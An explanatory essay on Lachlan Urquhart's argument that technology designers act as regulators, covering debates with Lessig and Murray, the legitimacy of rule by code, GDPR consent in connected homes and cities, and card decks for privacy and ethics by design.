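# Lachlan Urquhart on designers as regulators: user-centric regulation and ethics by design

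## Why Urquhart calls designers regulators

Lachlan Urquhart is a senior lecturer in technology law and human-computer interaction at the University of Edinburgh. In work dating back to his doctorate at the University of Nottingham, much of it co-written, he argues that the people who design digital systems regulate the people who use them, so regulating technology requires designers as well as legislators. He calls this approach user-centric regulation, meaning regulation through design that starts from how people actually use a technology.

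Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the field that studies how people use computers and designs systems around that use. Some HCI researchers time people as they try out a new interface. Others spend weeks observing a household to learn its routines, or build prototypes with the people who will use the product. As computers spread from the workplace into the home, many HCI researchers turned from efficiency towards culture, emotion and ethics.

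### From public agencies to designers

In *New Directions in Information Technology Law*, Urquhart and Rodden (2016) start their argument by contrasting two accounts of regulation. (Tom Rodden is a professor of computing who co-supervised Urquhart's thesis.) In 1985 the sociologist Philip Selznick described regulation as "sustained and focused control exercised by a public agency", acting on a mandate from the legislature, over activities that society generally regards as desirable. This description covers a data protection authority but not a software company.

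In 2002, the legal scholar Julia Black defined regulation much more broadly, as "the sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others" to meet standards or goals, with the intention of producing a broadly identified outcome. The means can include setting standards, gathering information and modifying behaviour. Her definition requires neither a public agency nor a legislative mandate, so it covers trade associations, auditors and charities. Urquhart and Rodden add the bodies that write the internet's technical standards, such as the World Wide Web Consortium. They think governments still have an authority that private bodies lack and often steer those bodies indirectly, but no longer have a monopoly on regulation.

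A system's designers decide which options its users see, which setting applies by default, and what the system will not do. In *Ethical Dimensions of User Centric Regulation* (2017), Urquhart describes this as mediating what users do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, in which a speed bump builds the instruction to slow down into the road, and drivers follow it with no police officer present. If regulation is a sustained attempt to change behaviour towards some goal, then designers, who make such choices for a living, are regulators.

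Black's definition of regulation requires an attempt and an intention, so it does not cover every designer who affects behaviour. A designer who sets a thermostat's default to save energy is trying to change what people do. One who carelessly buries a privacy setting three menus deep also changes what people do, perhaps more, but without trying to. Urquhart and Rodden rely mainly on Black, but they also cite Robert Baldwin and Martin Cave, who count all forms of social control as regulation, intended or not. That broader definition makes every designer a regulator, but it does the same for nearly everyone else, so the label becomes much less informative. The claim is more useful when limited to designers who set out to shape conduct, which still covers a great deal of commercial software.

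European law already relies on design. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires privacy by design, which means building data protection into a system from the start. Urquhart and Rodden read this as the law explicitly turning to technology designers. However, the legal duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and not on individual designers. In practice the controller can comply only through the people who build its systems, so the law depends on designers' work even though it barely addresses them directly.

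Urquhart also argues that nobody has properly defined the designers' role and that they need help with it. Part of the difficulty is timing. Lawyers often apply rules after something has gone wrong. In the abstract of *A Legal Turn in HCI* (2016), a Horizon CDT working paper on the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection), Urquhart and Rodden argue that regulation by design also means applying law to a system that does not exist yet. Legal texts are hard for non-lawyers to understand, and new statutes have no test cases to show what they require.

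Designers can also choose to go beyond what the law requires, which involves trading one value against another, such as safety against sustainability. Urquhart cites research by Anke van Gorp and Ibo van de Poel, who found that engineers tend to settle for any solution that meets their immediate requirements. Professional codes of ethics offer some guidance, though he notes the criticism that they protect a profession's reputation more than they raise its ambitions. For his doctoral thesis, *Towards user centric regulation* (2017), Urquhart interviewed experts about the practical obstacles to privacy by design and tested a deck of cards meant to help designers with it. He drew the idea of "regulatory literacy" from that work to describe the designer's part in regulation.

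### The quarrel with Lessig

The idea that technology can regulate is older than Urquhart's work. Joel Reidenberg, an American law professor, wrote in 1998 that technologists had become a policy community whether they liked it or not, and that their influence brought public responsibility. The best-known version is Lawrence Lessig's thesis that "code is law", which holds that software architecture can constrain behaviour as law does.

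In *Code v2*, Lessig (2006) uses smoking to explain his model of four constraints on behaviour. The law bans sales to minors and forbids smoking on aeroplanes. Under social norms, a smoker is expected to ask before lighting up in someone else's car. The market sets the price. Architecture, the fourth constraint, is the way the cigarette itself is made. Added nicotine makes it harder to give up, and a strong smell limits the places where anyone can smoke it. Each constraint can support or undermine the others, and a government can use any of them, for instance by taxing tobacco. Online, software takes the place of architecture. For example, a password requirement, like a locked door, keeps some people out of a site.

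Lessig draws the person under these pressures as a dot in the middle of four ovals, and calls it "pathetic". Urquhart and Rodden object that this model makes the individual a passive subject with no agency. They credit Andrew Murray, a professor of law at the London School of Economics, with correcting this. In Murray's model, which he calls network communitarianism, people belong to a community whose members affect one another, and the community decides whether an attempt to regulate it succeeds. A sensible regulator therefore watches how the community behaves and adjusts in response. Network Law Review's *The Not-So-Pathetic Dot Theory* quotes Murray describing this process as a "dialogue" through which regulation comes to reflect social change.

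Urquhart and Rodden want to go further than Murray. They say the people in his model can act but remain nodes in a set of interacting social systems. A model that abstract cannot show what happens when a parent and a teenager disagree about a door lock that records who comes home and when. Understanding that requires studying the people and the lock together, which HCI researchers know how to do.

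Urquhart's criticism that Lessig portrays users as "passive dots with no agency" is fair to Lessig's diagram, but it overlooks his chapters on online communities. Lessig introduces the dot as a way of looking at regulation from the position of the person under constraint, and he says that constraints can enable as well as restrict. The members of the online communities he describes are active. His longest example is Second Life, a virtual world whose residents built most of what was in it. On a given day, he reports, 15 per cent of them were editing the scripts that made it run. He also points out that people leave when the code makes a place unattractive, though they lose more by leaving some places than others, because a character built up over months in one game is worthless in the next.

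Mayer-Schonberger (2008), in *Demystifying Lessig*, made nearly the opposite criticism, that Lessig puts too much weight on market choices and so treats social problems as separate individual decisions. If that is right, Lessig's users are not passive, since they do choose, though mostly between staying and leaving. He can still be criticised more narrowly for saying little about ordinary use, in which people keep the product but misunderstand it, share it, argue over it or find a way round it.

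Urquhart and Rodden are right that Murray speaks of nodes. *Nodes and gravity in virtual space* (Murray, 2011) proposes a theory of "regulatory gravity" that models how much communicative power each node has. But Murray insists that an online community is a community as well as a collection of nodes, and a node with power over the outcome is not passive. His earlier book, *The Regulation of Cyberspace* (2007), gives a full chapter to online communities, with case studies that include the scandal over tickets for the Live 8 concerts, so he did look at particular people in particular disputes. However, he was asking which connections a regulator should work through, and a designer deciding what a heating control should do at bedtime needs a different kind of knowledge. Urquhart and Rodden have found a real gap between the two kinds of inquiry, but it is less clear that they have found a mistake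 in Murray's.

Urquhart also acknowledges that designers have limited control, because users do not simply carry out a designer's plan. He cites the philosopher Don Ihde, who observed that people use claw hammers for pulling nails, for violence and for art. This is consistent with the attack on the passive dot. It also means that a designer regulates with far less certainty than the phrase "code is law" suggests.

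### The problem of legitimacy

Urquhart and Rodden quote the Dutch legal scholar Ronald Leenes, who defines regulators broadly to include anyone who deliberately controls the behaviour of others, because such control needs a justification. On this view, designers who control users' behaviour must justify doing so, and they are badly placed to do it. They are unelected and work for companies, mostly in private, and Urquhart concedes that they do not face the standards of accountability and transparency that apply to the state.

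Code makes matters worse, because it can take away the opportunity to disobey. In Lessig's example, Second Life let landowners keep other people off their property, up to a height of 15 metres. A trespasser on real land can walk in, face a penalty and tell a judge that the rule is unjust or does not apply to the case. In Second Life, a programmer had chosen the 15-metre limit, but users could no more break it than they could break the law of gravity.

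Legal theorists have long worried about this. Roger Brownsword's moral concern is that people no longer do right by choice when technology leaves them no way to do wrong. Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, asks for technology that people can still resist and challenge in court. Laurence Diver, a legal scholar and former web developer, builds on both in *Digisprudence* (2022). He points out that a private company can restrict what people do through code without following the constitutional procedures that bind a democratic legislature. He concludes that developers should not release code that fails a test of legitimacy.

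Diver wants that test to happen while the code is being written, and he matches the troubling features of rule by code with things a designer can build in. Code applies its rules rigidly, so users need room to choose. It is opaque, so they should be able to see where it came from, what it is for and how it operates. Its immediate effect is a reason to build in delay, and its resistance to later change is a reason to build in oversight. He ranks contestability, including a court's ability to examine the evidence of what a system did, above all of these.

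Urquhart argues that HCI designers can earn legitimacy through their closeness to users. They interview people, observe them at home, and test and revise prototypes. In participatory design, which developed in Scandinavian workplaces, the future users of a system help to shape it. In value-sensitive design, the team works out which human values a system affects and studies its effects on the people concerned. A regulator who knows how people live with a technology is better able to write rules that suit their lives.

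That is a good argument for better rules but a weaker one for designers' authority, because understanding what people need doesn't give designers permission to decide for them or make designers answerable to them afterwards. A design team could spend a year with twenty households, understand them perfectly, and then ship whatever its employer preferred. The households could not vote the team out or appeal against its decision, and might never learn that it had made one. Twenty households also don't represent everyone who will buy the product, or the visitors who walk past its camera. Urquhart reports a related criticism of value-sensitive design, that its practitioners too easily take Western liberal values as the default.

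Participatory design comes closer to an answer than observation does, since it gives users a say in the design. But Urquhart notes that labour law supplied the mandate for the Scandinavian precedent. The workers were taking part in decisions about their own jobs, backed by legal rights. Most consumer technology has no such mandate, and someone who buys a smart speaker has no comparable say in its design.

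Daithí Mac Síthigh, a scholar of internet law, raised the same issue in July 2016, when he reviewed the working paper on the Internet of Things for Jotwell, an online journal in which academics write about recent work they admire. He thought the borrowing from Scandinavian labour relations "might prove a turn too far for some", given the business models of social media and the sharing economy. He also observed that some of the ideas were still developing and that key contributions came from placing two literatures next to each other. Still, he called the study fascinating and liked its attention to specifically legal values. He thought the proposals were usable even in the short term because the paper tied them to the growing legal mandates for privacy by design.

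That last remark points to a firmer basis for legitimacy than closeness to users. When a designer carries out a duty imposed by a legislature, the authority comes from the legislature, and a regulator or a court can check the result. Knowledge of users then helps the designer do the job well. Legitimacy is a greater problem when the designer, or the company, chooses the goal as well as the means. Urquhart has given closeness varying weight. In 2017 he called it "one route" to legitimacy and, later in the same paper, the designers' "key route". In *The Moral-IT Deck*, a paper about a set of cards for ethical reflection, Urquhart and Craigon (2020) wrote only that HCI specialists "could have some regulatory legitimacy".

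### Accountable Design

The theory has since spread from connected devices to artificial intelligence. In *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022), Urquhart, Glenn McGarry and Andy Crabtree argued that the EU's proposed AI rules put HCI at the centre of regulation, mainly by requiring human oversight. Cambridge University Press published Urquhart's book on the subject, *Accountable Design: Bringing Law into Human-Centred Computing*, in 2026, according to the University of Edinburgh's profile of Urquhart. The framework takes its name from the book's title.

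The publisher's description of Urquhart's *Accountable Design* (2026) presents the new concept as a way to incorporate legal values into human-centred design, and calls for technology designers and lawyers to work more closely together. Much of this continues the working paper of ten years earlier, in which Urquhart and Rodden proposed that HCI extend its interest in human values to legal ones. The stated aim is now "legally accountable technologies". Critics say accountability is missing when designers regulate, but a product can be legally accountable without being accountable to its users.

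The book covers a wider range of technology than the early papers. According to iHub's *Accountable Design* (2026), the abstract for a September seminar on the book at a Dutch research centre, Urquhart applies the approach to Internet of Things systems that contain AI, for which he has coined the term "Clever Computing". The book offers design methods along with the broader framework, and in three case studies he examines how to design for privacy, security, trust and safety in homes, cities and biometric systems.

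## Privacy and consent in connected homes and cities

The early papers apply user-centric regulation mainly to the connected home, where a thermostat or a door lock collects data about everyone who lives there and often their guests. In *New Directions*, Urquhart and Rodden take three concepts that HCI designers already use and match each to a problem in privacy law.

### Three design concepts

Provenance means an object's recorded history, such as who has owned a violin. HCI researchers have built objects that carry a digital record of their own history. One is the Carolan guitar, whose decoration contains machine-readable codes. The codes link to an account of the guitar's travels, photographs of recent gigs and videos of the people who have played it.

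The relevant law is the right to be forgotten in Article 17 of the GDPR, which lets people have their personal data erased if, for example, they withdraw their consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for keeping it. Exceptions include freedom of expression and archiving in the public interest. Erasing a video at a former player's request protects that person but removes part of a history that other people value. Urquhart and Rodden think complete deletion will sometimes be right, but that designers could also build intermediate options, such as expiry dates, records that gradually become harder to retrieve, and the blurring or merging of old entries. A lawyer would still have to check each option, since a blurred entry that identifies someone is still personal data.

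An affordance is an action that a design makes possible for a particular user. The design writer Don Norman, who popularised the term, calls a cue that shows the user the action, such as the handle on a cup, a "signifier". For Urquhart and Rodden, the legal problem is control over personal data. A right to stop a recording in a living room is of little use if the device has no obvious way to stop it. The choice of affordance also affects behaviour. Anyone in the room can turn off a microphone that has a switch, but only the owner can turn it off if the control is a setting in the owner's app.

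How people respond to monitoring at home depends on their relationships. Urquhart and Rodden cite an American study of 13 teenagers and 11 parents by Blase Ur and colleagues. It found broad support for connected door locks, but also that monitoring could damage trust between parents and teenagers, and that the teenagers would find ways to resist it. In Finland, Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues recorded 12 people at home for six months. The participants grew used to the surveillance, but they also changed their behaviour to control what the researchers saw. Both studies are small, but they support the point that a designer can't predict a device's effect from its specification.

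A trajectory is a user's path through an experience over time. Steve Benford and colleagues developed the idea for theatre, art installations and games played across a city. The designer plans a path, but each participant takes a different one, so the designer also prepares for people to wander off and come back.

Urquhart and Rodden apply this to consent, which companies usually obtain by showing a long contract once and asking the user to tick a box. They cite an estimate that the average American would need 201 hours a year to read every privacy policy they are meant to read. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who co-supervised Urquhart's thesis, predicted that consent to the Internet of Things would almost always be illusory or of low quality. Some scholars would therefore regulate how companies use data instead of how they collect it. But Urquhart and Rodden want to keep consent and spread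 it over the life of the product, planning it under four headings: time, actors, space and interface. For instance, a smart thermostat might ask for consent again when an energy bill arrives, and use lights, sounds or speech where it has no room for text.

The problem has persisted since their paper. Lewis Silkin's *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026), a note for the law firm's clients, describes a smart thermostat owner who installs the device and agrees to a dense privacy notice. Within days, the thermostat is sending third parties a detailed picture of the household's routine.

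### One house, four people

In an invented example, Anna owns a house and lives there with her fifteen-year-old daughter, Chloe, and a lodger, Ben. She installs a heating system with a motion sensor in every room, and a front-door lock that logs who comes home and when. Her father, David, visits for a weekend.

While setting up the system, Anna learns what it collects and agrees that the manufacturer may use the motion data to control the heating. When the first energy bill arrives, the app shows her what the system has inferred about the household's routine and asks whether the manufacturer may share this with her energy supplier. She agrees, but changes her mind in the summer and stops the sharing without losing the heating. The manufacturer deletes what it no longer needs and tells the supplier to erase its copy.

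Ben learns about the sensors before he moves in, from a notice in his room and a light that shows when the sensor is on. He agrees to motion sensing because it keeps the room warm. Then he starts working nights and doesn't want his landlady to know when he is asleep, so he turns the sensor off at the wall without asking her. When he moves out, the manufacturer erases the data from his room. Ben's data from the hall is harder to erase because the sensor there recorded everyone together. Reducing the old readings to monthly totals would remove Ben's comings and goings and still leave Anna a heating record.

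Chloe learns about the lock from her mother, Anna, and from a tone that sounds each time it logs her. She can't easily refuse, but the designer can give them options to negotiate, such as a setting that tells Anna her daughter is home without storing the time. Chloe agrees to that, and at seventeen she persuades Anna to turn it off. As an adult she has the remaining logs erased. The GDPR's preamble stresses the right to erasure for people who consented as children.

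David finds the guest-room sensor switched off, with a short explanation beside the switch. He turns it on because the room is cold, then off again at bedtime. The system deletes the weekend's readings when he leaves.

A single consent screen would have recorded only the consent Anna gave on her phone on the day of installation. It would have missed the other three people's choices and any later change of mind. It would also have let Anna decide for Ben, although she is his landlady and he has reasons to keep his schedule from her.

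In spring 2016, Urquhart interviewed six lawyers and seven technologists in the UK for his doctorate, and they described several of these difficulties. *White Noise from the White Goods* (Urquhart, 2018) reports the interviews under pseudonyms. Findlay, a privacy consultant, noted that a device without a screen must rely on a phone to inform people. The company must also keep evidence of consent, and it may not know whose phone it is. Innes, a lawyer, found consent straightforward for a fitness band with one account, but much harder in a building whose cameras and sensors record many people. The landlord, the tenants and the service providers may each use the data for their own purposes, so even identifying who is legally responsible is hard.

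Blair, who runs a law firm, doubted that anyone who has paid £250 for a thermostat freely accepts new terms when the alternative is to stop using it. This is why it matters that Anna can stop the sharing and keep the heating. Allan, a specialist in digital identity, pointed out that people can't exercise their rights against a third party they have never heard of. These opinions come from thirteen experienced professionals and are good evidence of where the law is hard to apply. They are weaker evidence of what households want, because Urquhart did not interview residents for the study.

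The law may also give Anna duties towards the others. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but Urquhart and Chen (2020), in *On the Principle of Accountability*, show that the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš*, the court refused it to a householder whose security camera covered part of a public space. In *Fashion ID*, it held that a website with a Facebook "Like" button shared responsibility for the data the button collected and had to inform visitors and obtain their consent. Urquhart and Chen compare the website to a householder who switches on a device that sends guests' data to its manufacturer.

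The exemption never covers the manufacturer, but the manufacturer's duties to a guest are still unclear. Urquhart and Chen discuss a guest-room thermostat whose readings only the homeowner can see. If the exemption frees the homeowner from informing the guest, that duty might disappear or pass to the manufacturer. They conclude that a regulator or a court will have to decide.

They also draw on research into who controls such devices. Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner found that the person who wants the technology, usually a man, tends to manage it for everyone else. They recommended physical controls, temporary access for short-term occupants and a way to delete or move data when someone leaves, and the illustration uses all three. However, a request for consent with every bill could become one more message that people dismiss. Timo Jakobi and colleagues found that residents wanted detailed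 information at first, but after some years only when the system failed or needed attention. It might be better to ask only when the company wants to collect something new or share it with someone else.

### Legal uncertainty as a seam

In a city, people pass sensors that they did not install and may not notice. Urquhart and Ewa Luger, then a researcher at Microsoft, asked how people can agree to data processing they don't know about. Their article, *Smart Cities* (2015), was written for SCL, a British society of technology lawyers.

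In *Ethical Dimensions*, Urquhart approaches privacy and consent through seamful design. Computer scientists had long hoped to build seamless systems, so well integrated into daily life that nobody notices them. Real systems have gaps, such as streets where a phone loses its signal. Seamful design, an idea he takes from Matthew Chalmers and Areti Galani, means showing users these gaps so they can account for them. For example, a map could shade the streets without a signal.

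Urquhart proposes treating legal uncertainty as another seam. When he wrote, the GDPR was already law but would not apply until May 2018, so there were no test cases. His main example is sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, genetic data and biometric data used to identify people. Article 9 prohibits processing this data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent, but the GDPR does not define "explicit". Urquhart suggests that designers take the legal text as a minimum, ask users what they think explicit consent requires, and make the uncertainty visible in the product. He hopes this will lead to new interpretations. He also suggests that designers could let people go "under the radar" in a monitored city, supported by their legal right to object.

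Suppose a transport company wants to replace tickets with cameras that recognise passengers' faces. At a workshop, residents say that walking through a specially marked gate shows consent clearly enough. The designer builds the gate and adds a sign saying that lawyers disagree about whether this counts as explicit consent. Passengers must then judge a legal risk that the company's own lawyers could not resolve. The residents could not consent for anyone else, and none of this binds a data protection authority or a court. Either could decide that the company needed a separate statement from each passenger and had therefore processed their faces unlawfully. The fine can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

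A regulator can consult users too, and its interpretation carries more weight. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, published final guidance on connected consumer products in June 2026. According to ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026), the guidance followed a 12-week consultation with the public and industry, and covers how to ask for informed consent and what tools people need to exercise their rights. ICO's *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (2026) also addresses who counts as a controller and how to apply data protection by design. The guidance covers consumer products, not street cameras, and a court could still disagree with it. But Urquhart's proposal could realistically be used in consultations like this one, with designers supplying evidence of what people understand and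 want to help the regulator decide what the law requires.

Uncertainty is also a reason to collect less. In focus groups that Urquhart and Luger describe in SCL, all the designers asked to design for explicit consent limited the flow of data by default and preferred local storage to automatic uploads. The transport company could keep each passenger's facial data on the passenger's own phone. It would still need valid consent, but if it had misjudged the law, both the company and its passengers would have much less to lose. One lawyer Urquhart interviewed, whom he calls Campbell, thought privacy by design had potential for implementing agreed legal standards, but was more doubtful about using technology as a substitute for legal protections.

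### What designers cannot control

Urquhart connects the unplanned uses of Ihde's claw hammer with what Ihde calls "multistability", meaning that the same object comes to be used differently in different settings. Verbeek concludes that designers have a moral duty to try to anticipate how a product will shape what people do. Urquhart accepts this but says that the gap between intended and actual use makes forecasting hard. In a 2017 interview with Urban Technologies, a blog on technology and the city, he said the same gap limits what designers can achieve as regulators.

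Anna's lock shows how serious the gap can be. A log that reassures a parent can also help an abusive partner track someone, and the abuser needs no technical skill, only the access the product already gives. Urquhart and Chen cite Diana Freed and colleagues, who studied such abuse and recommended reviewing products for it during design or changing defaults, for example to stop displaying recent locations. Such a change makes the product safer for some households and less useful to others. The trajectories framework allows for people who leave the planned path, but it comes from performances and games, where organisers can guide participants back, whereas a private home has no organiser to do this.

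In a city, designers also have less say over what gets built. Urquhart lists investors, local and national government, industry, retailers and residents, who have competing demands and different amounts of influence. He mentions the packaged systems that multinational companies sell to local authorities as a "smart city in a box". A designer who joins after the authority has signed a contract for one of these systems can improve the signs and the app, but probably can't move the cameras or change who receives the data.

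Co-design is also difficult at this scale. Some people visit a city for a day and others live there for decades, and Urquhart adds that each neighbourhood has its own habits, which a new system may disrupt. In the interview with Urban Technologies, he advised local authorities to engage with citizens as users and to look at the particular places where they install technology, not only at the city as a whole. Authorities would then understand each place better, but they would also find conflicting requirements, and an authority that buys one system for the whole city has to choose between them.

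## Card decks for bringing law and ethics into design

Designers who control a product often know little about the law that applies to it. In *Making Privacy by Design a Reality?*, Urquhart (2016) argued that handing them legislation and case law is a poor way to start. Since 2015, he and several co-authors have instead tried decks of cards that a team works through while its product is still an idea. Designers already knew the format, because they use "ideation cards" to prompt new ideas.

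### The privacy cards

*Playing the Legal Card* (Luger et al., 2015) describes the first deck, which Luger and Urquhart made with Tom Rodden and Michael Golembewski. They asked seven legal academics about four parts of the draft GDPR: data breaches, explicit consent, the right to be forgotten and privacy by design. They used the answers to make five regulation cards. Another thirty cards described systems to design, users to design for, and constraints such as low cost. One of the academics warned that the whole approach could turn debates about ethics and law into "mere software design issues".

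Twenty-one designers tried the deck in four groups. Each group drew its cards face down and had 30 minutes to design something. At five-minute intervals, it turned over the system card, then the user, the constraints and finally the regulations. Because the regulations came last, the researchers could see whether a group had thought about privacy before reading them.

Three of the groups had, and began protecting users' data as soon as they knew what the system was. The fourth, mostly systems architects, had to design a car that takes over from bad drivers, for people with criminal records or on probation. They stored the data in the car, but mainly so that the company would know nothing if the police came asking. When the consent card turned up, they proposed projecting the information onto the windscreen and treating the driver as agreeing by starting the engine. Then one of them realised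 that they had designed "the Ubicomp equivalent of terms and conditions". (Ubicomp is short for ubiquitous computing, meaning computers built into everyday surroundings.)

A group of mainly HCI specialists did better with a wearable health monitor for "everyone". They designed a charm bracelet with a bead for each type of data, and the wearer consented to sharing that data by clipping on the bead. Having to suit everyone led them to make the design customisable, so the user card helped at least as much as the legal ones.

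The designers knew little about the law. Eleven had received only basic training, and five, including one specialist, had a working knowledge. They wanted to protect users but rarely connected this with data protection law, which they saw as lawyers' work. One systems architect called regulation "an afterthought". When the groups ranked their cards by importance, they put regulation just behind the system and the user, though this came at the end of a session that had built up to the legal cards. The designers also felt ill-equipped to act as regulators.

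Urquhart then wrote the legal text for a larger deck covering the whole GDPR. Horizon CDT's *New Information Privacy (by Design) Cards* (2016) lists the deck's five legal suits: designers' responsibilities, users' rights, the principles of data protection, international transfers, and basic definitions. Urquhart found it hard to convey what each provision was for without filling the card with jargon.

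He tried this deck with interface designers, programmers and business strategists from a range of organisations. In Horizon's *Regulatory challenges of emerging data drive technologies*, an interview about his research, he recalls that a follow-up focus group turned into a legal "clinic", with participants asking about their own businesses. Small companies, unlike many large ones, have no department to answer such questions. Urquhart had already suggested that data protection authorities and professional bodies, such as the British Computer Society, should help provide this support. The project's web page, University of Nottingham's *information privacy by design cards*, also names support for small firms and start-ups as the main need found in the research.

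Participants thought the cards would help a small firm work out which questions to ask. But the focus group had a technology lawyer with them, and two groups in the 2015 workshops had to ask the facilitator for more detail about data breaches. A start-up that uses the deck alone will have nobody to answer such questions.

Urquhart's idea of "regulatory literacy" came out of this work, and the workshops support a fairly modest version of it. A designer with this literacy would notice when a design choice raises a legal question and take the question to a lawyer early. The literacy would not equip a designer to settle what counts as explicit consent, but it would have helped the architects with the windscreen, who saw the problem only after they had designed the car.

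### The Moral-IT deck

Urquhart and Peter Craigon, a research fellow at Nottingham, extended the method from privacy law to ethics by design, in which developers identify and address ethical risks while designing a system. Their Moral-IT deck looks like a pack of playing cards, with 52 cards in four suits. The privacy suit includes location privacy, the ethics suit includes wellbeing and power asymmetry, the security suit includes secrecy and physical safety, and the law suit includes liability. Each card has an open question about "your technology", worded so that the team has to explain itself. The aces have more provocative questions, such as what the most embarrassing thing about the technology is. Horizon's *Moral IT and Legal IT Decks* offers the cards as a free download, along with a companion deck that explains five European legal frameworks on data protection and cybersecurity.

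A team can use the cards however it likes, but Urquhart and Craigon also designed a board to go with them. The board is a short version of an impact assessment, in which an organisation formally predicts a project's harms and plans how to avoid them. A small firm may not have the time and money for a full assessment.

The team starts by describing its technology in one corner of the board and the main ethical risk in another. It picks about five cards relevant to this risk, ranks them from least to most important, and notes its reasons underneath. Below each card it places a safeguard, which can be another card or an idea of its own. On the bottom row it records possible obstacles to the safeguard, such as legal, organisational, social or technical ones.

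One group that tried the board worked on affective computing, technology that detects or responds to people's emotions. Its system used a camera to follow how people played games. The camera picked out points of interest and did not store a picture, but the group expected people to assume the worst, so it chose misunderstanding as its main risk. The group laid out more than a dozen cards, ignoring the suggested limit of five, in two clusters, one for what people think the system does and one for what it actually does. It chose the meaningful transparency card as its safeguard.

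The group had difficulty with the bottom row. They wanted to "decamera the camera", and considered showing the data as a liquid that fills a container, drains away when the user deletes it, and becomes diluted when mixed with other people's. Someone mentioned a USB stick that swells as it fills up. But data is not a liquid, and the group began to worry that these displays were "parlour tricks" that would misrepresent the system to reassure people, though they never settled on an honest alternative.

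In this example, the cards helped the group turn a vague commitment to transparency into a precise problem: the explanations people would find easiest to grasp were also misleading. The cards could not solve that problem, but the group could run an experiment, such as showing people several displays and checking which one left them with accurate beliefs about what the camera keeps.

### What the workshops found

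*The Moral-IT Deck* reports five workshops with 20 people in total, lasting 2.5 hours on average. Sixteen of the participants belonged to four academic research groups. The other four worked in finance, software and human resources, and discussed car insurance priced on the customer's behaviour. Urquhart and Craigon recorded the discussions and analysed the transcripts thematically, labelling passages and grouping the labels into recurring themes.

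Urquhart and Craigon found that the cards "levelled the playing field". Groups usually shared out the deck, and each participant had to read their cards aloud and argue for them. In the insurance group, one participant insisted that bias was a worse problem than loss of autonomy, until a colleague conceded, "I think she's trumped us". The researchers also think people found it easier to raise an awkward issue when it was already on a card.

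That is plausible, but the evidence is a selection of exchanges. Urquhart and Craigon do not report how much each person spoke, although they had the recordings, and they had no sessions without cards for comparison. One of the groups had only two people.

The evidence on clustering is stronger because the finished boards record it. Participants often treated the issues on the cards as connected. A group designing an app for bus passengers put liability, criminality and duty of care together, then used the card on attribution and responsibility to connect clusters. Groups also interpreted the same card differently. "Privacy in public" made one group think about bystanders in photographs, another about insurers misusing location data, and a third about a digital gift that plays something embarrassing when the recipient opens it in front of other people.

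Urquhart and Craigon call their third finding "intertwined ethics". Philosophers distinguish theories that judge an action by its consequences from theories that judge the character of the person acting, but the participants moved freely between the two. The affective-computing group wanted credit for its good intentions. A group building a device to store older people's memories worried about consequences, including who would control a person's image after death. The insurance group combined the two when it worried that a developer could write software with good intentions and still be unable to stop someone else from misusing it. A tool that made developers choose one ethical theory would probably suit them badly.

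None of this shows that any product changed or that its users were better protected. Urquhart and Craigon report a single session with each group and no later check on what the group built. They gave participants questionnaires before and after the workshops, but the paper concentrates on the discussions. To find out whether the deck works, researchers would have to follow teams for months, compare them with similar teams that never used it, and examine what both released.

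The choice of values is also open to dispute, since Urquhart and Craigon wrote the deck from their own training in computing, law and related fields. They acknowledge this and say that teams can reject or replace cards. They also included blank cards for anything missing, and some participants looked for a card on consent and didn't find one. However, only participants can fill in the blank cards, so the drivers whose movements the insurer would track had no chance to add one.

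Printed cards also go out of date. In the 2015 workshops, participants discussed the draft GDPR's 24-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. The final law allows 72 hours.

Members of the insurance group said that a company starts with the law, which determines what it may do, and considers ethics afterwards. They also feared that if they paid for safeguards, a less scrupulous rival would enter the same market without that cost and undercut them. The academic groups had no product to sell and did not face this pressure. A team can know what it ought to do and still work for a company that thinks it can't afford to do it, so more knowledge won't remove the pressure, and a law that binds every competitor would help more.

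### How much authority designers have

Three interview studies from 2026 help to show whether better-informed designers could act on what they learned, although none of them tested Urquhart's cards.

Lack of knowledge is still an obstacle. Maloku, Klymenko and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Starts with UI*, interviewed 15 people who design, build or research user interfaces, nine of them in Germany. Nearly all admitted some uncertainty about privacy, and some guessed or copied their competitors. None could name a source they relied on. Many left the matter to other departments, including one who "just waited around to hear back from legal".

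One of these designers asked for "some sort of checklist". Urquhart and Craigon set out to avoid one because a team could tick every box and declare its product ethical. Maloku and colleagues instead produced a catalogue of eight privacy patterns with visual examples to copy. Eleven workshop participants mostly agreed in a survey that it was useful, but this is again evidence of approval, not of better products. The two approaches suit different jobs. A designer laying out an ordinary consent screen needs a good example more than a discussion, but the affective-computing group had no established pattern to copy.

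Designers who know and care about privacy can still be overruled. Yao, Cheng and Guo (2026), in *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law*, interviewed 12 designers in seven countries who already advocated for privacy at work. Most had little say in the final product. At one online retailer, a dispute over a cookie banner went up to management, which told the team to do only the minimum. Clients overruled freelancers, and developers rejected designs after the handover because a feature needed the data. One designer put the chance of any impact in a big company at "like zero". This complicates Urquhart's contrast between large and small firms, since a large firm may have many lawyers and still give its designers no influence.

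Yao and colleagues recruited five of their participants through articles the designers had written about privacy, and the rest through LinkedIn and personal contacts. People this committed probably start more arguments than most designers, and so lose more. The researchers also heard only the designers' side. Still, if these designers rarely get their way, less motivated ones probably don't either.

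Their interviews also give some support for regulatory literacy. A designer at a recruitment company noticed that its emails had no unsubscribe link. The team leader knew but did nothing. The designer began to push back after learning that in some countries people could sue over this. A manager who ignores an ethical argument may respond to a legal risk, so a designer who knows some law can argue more effectively, even without more authority.

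Designers of smart-home products seem to have more freedom. In *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 practitioners at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, mostly in India and the UK. Nineteen were designers or user researchers, and the others were mainly engineers. The interviewees described company policy as fixed, but one said of a rule that "how it shows up at home is a design decision". They helped choose default settings, the tone of a voice assistant and how much a device does without asking. If users fell silent or stopped using a feature, some teams took this as a sign of discomfort and made the device less proactive.

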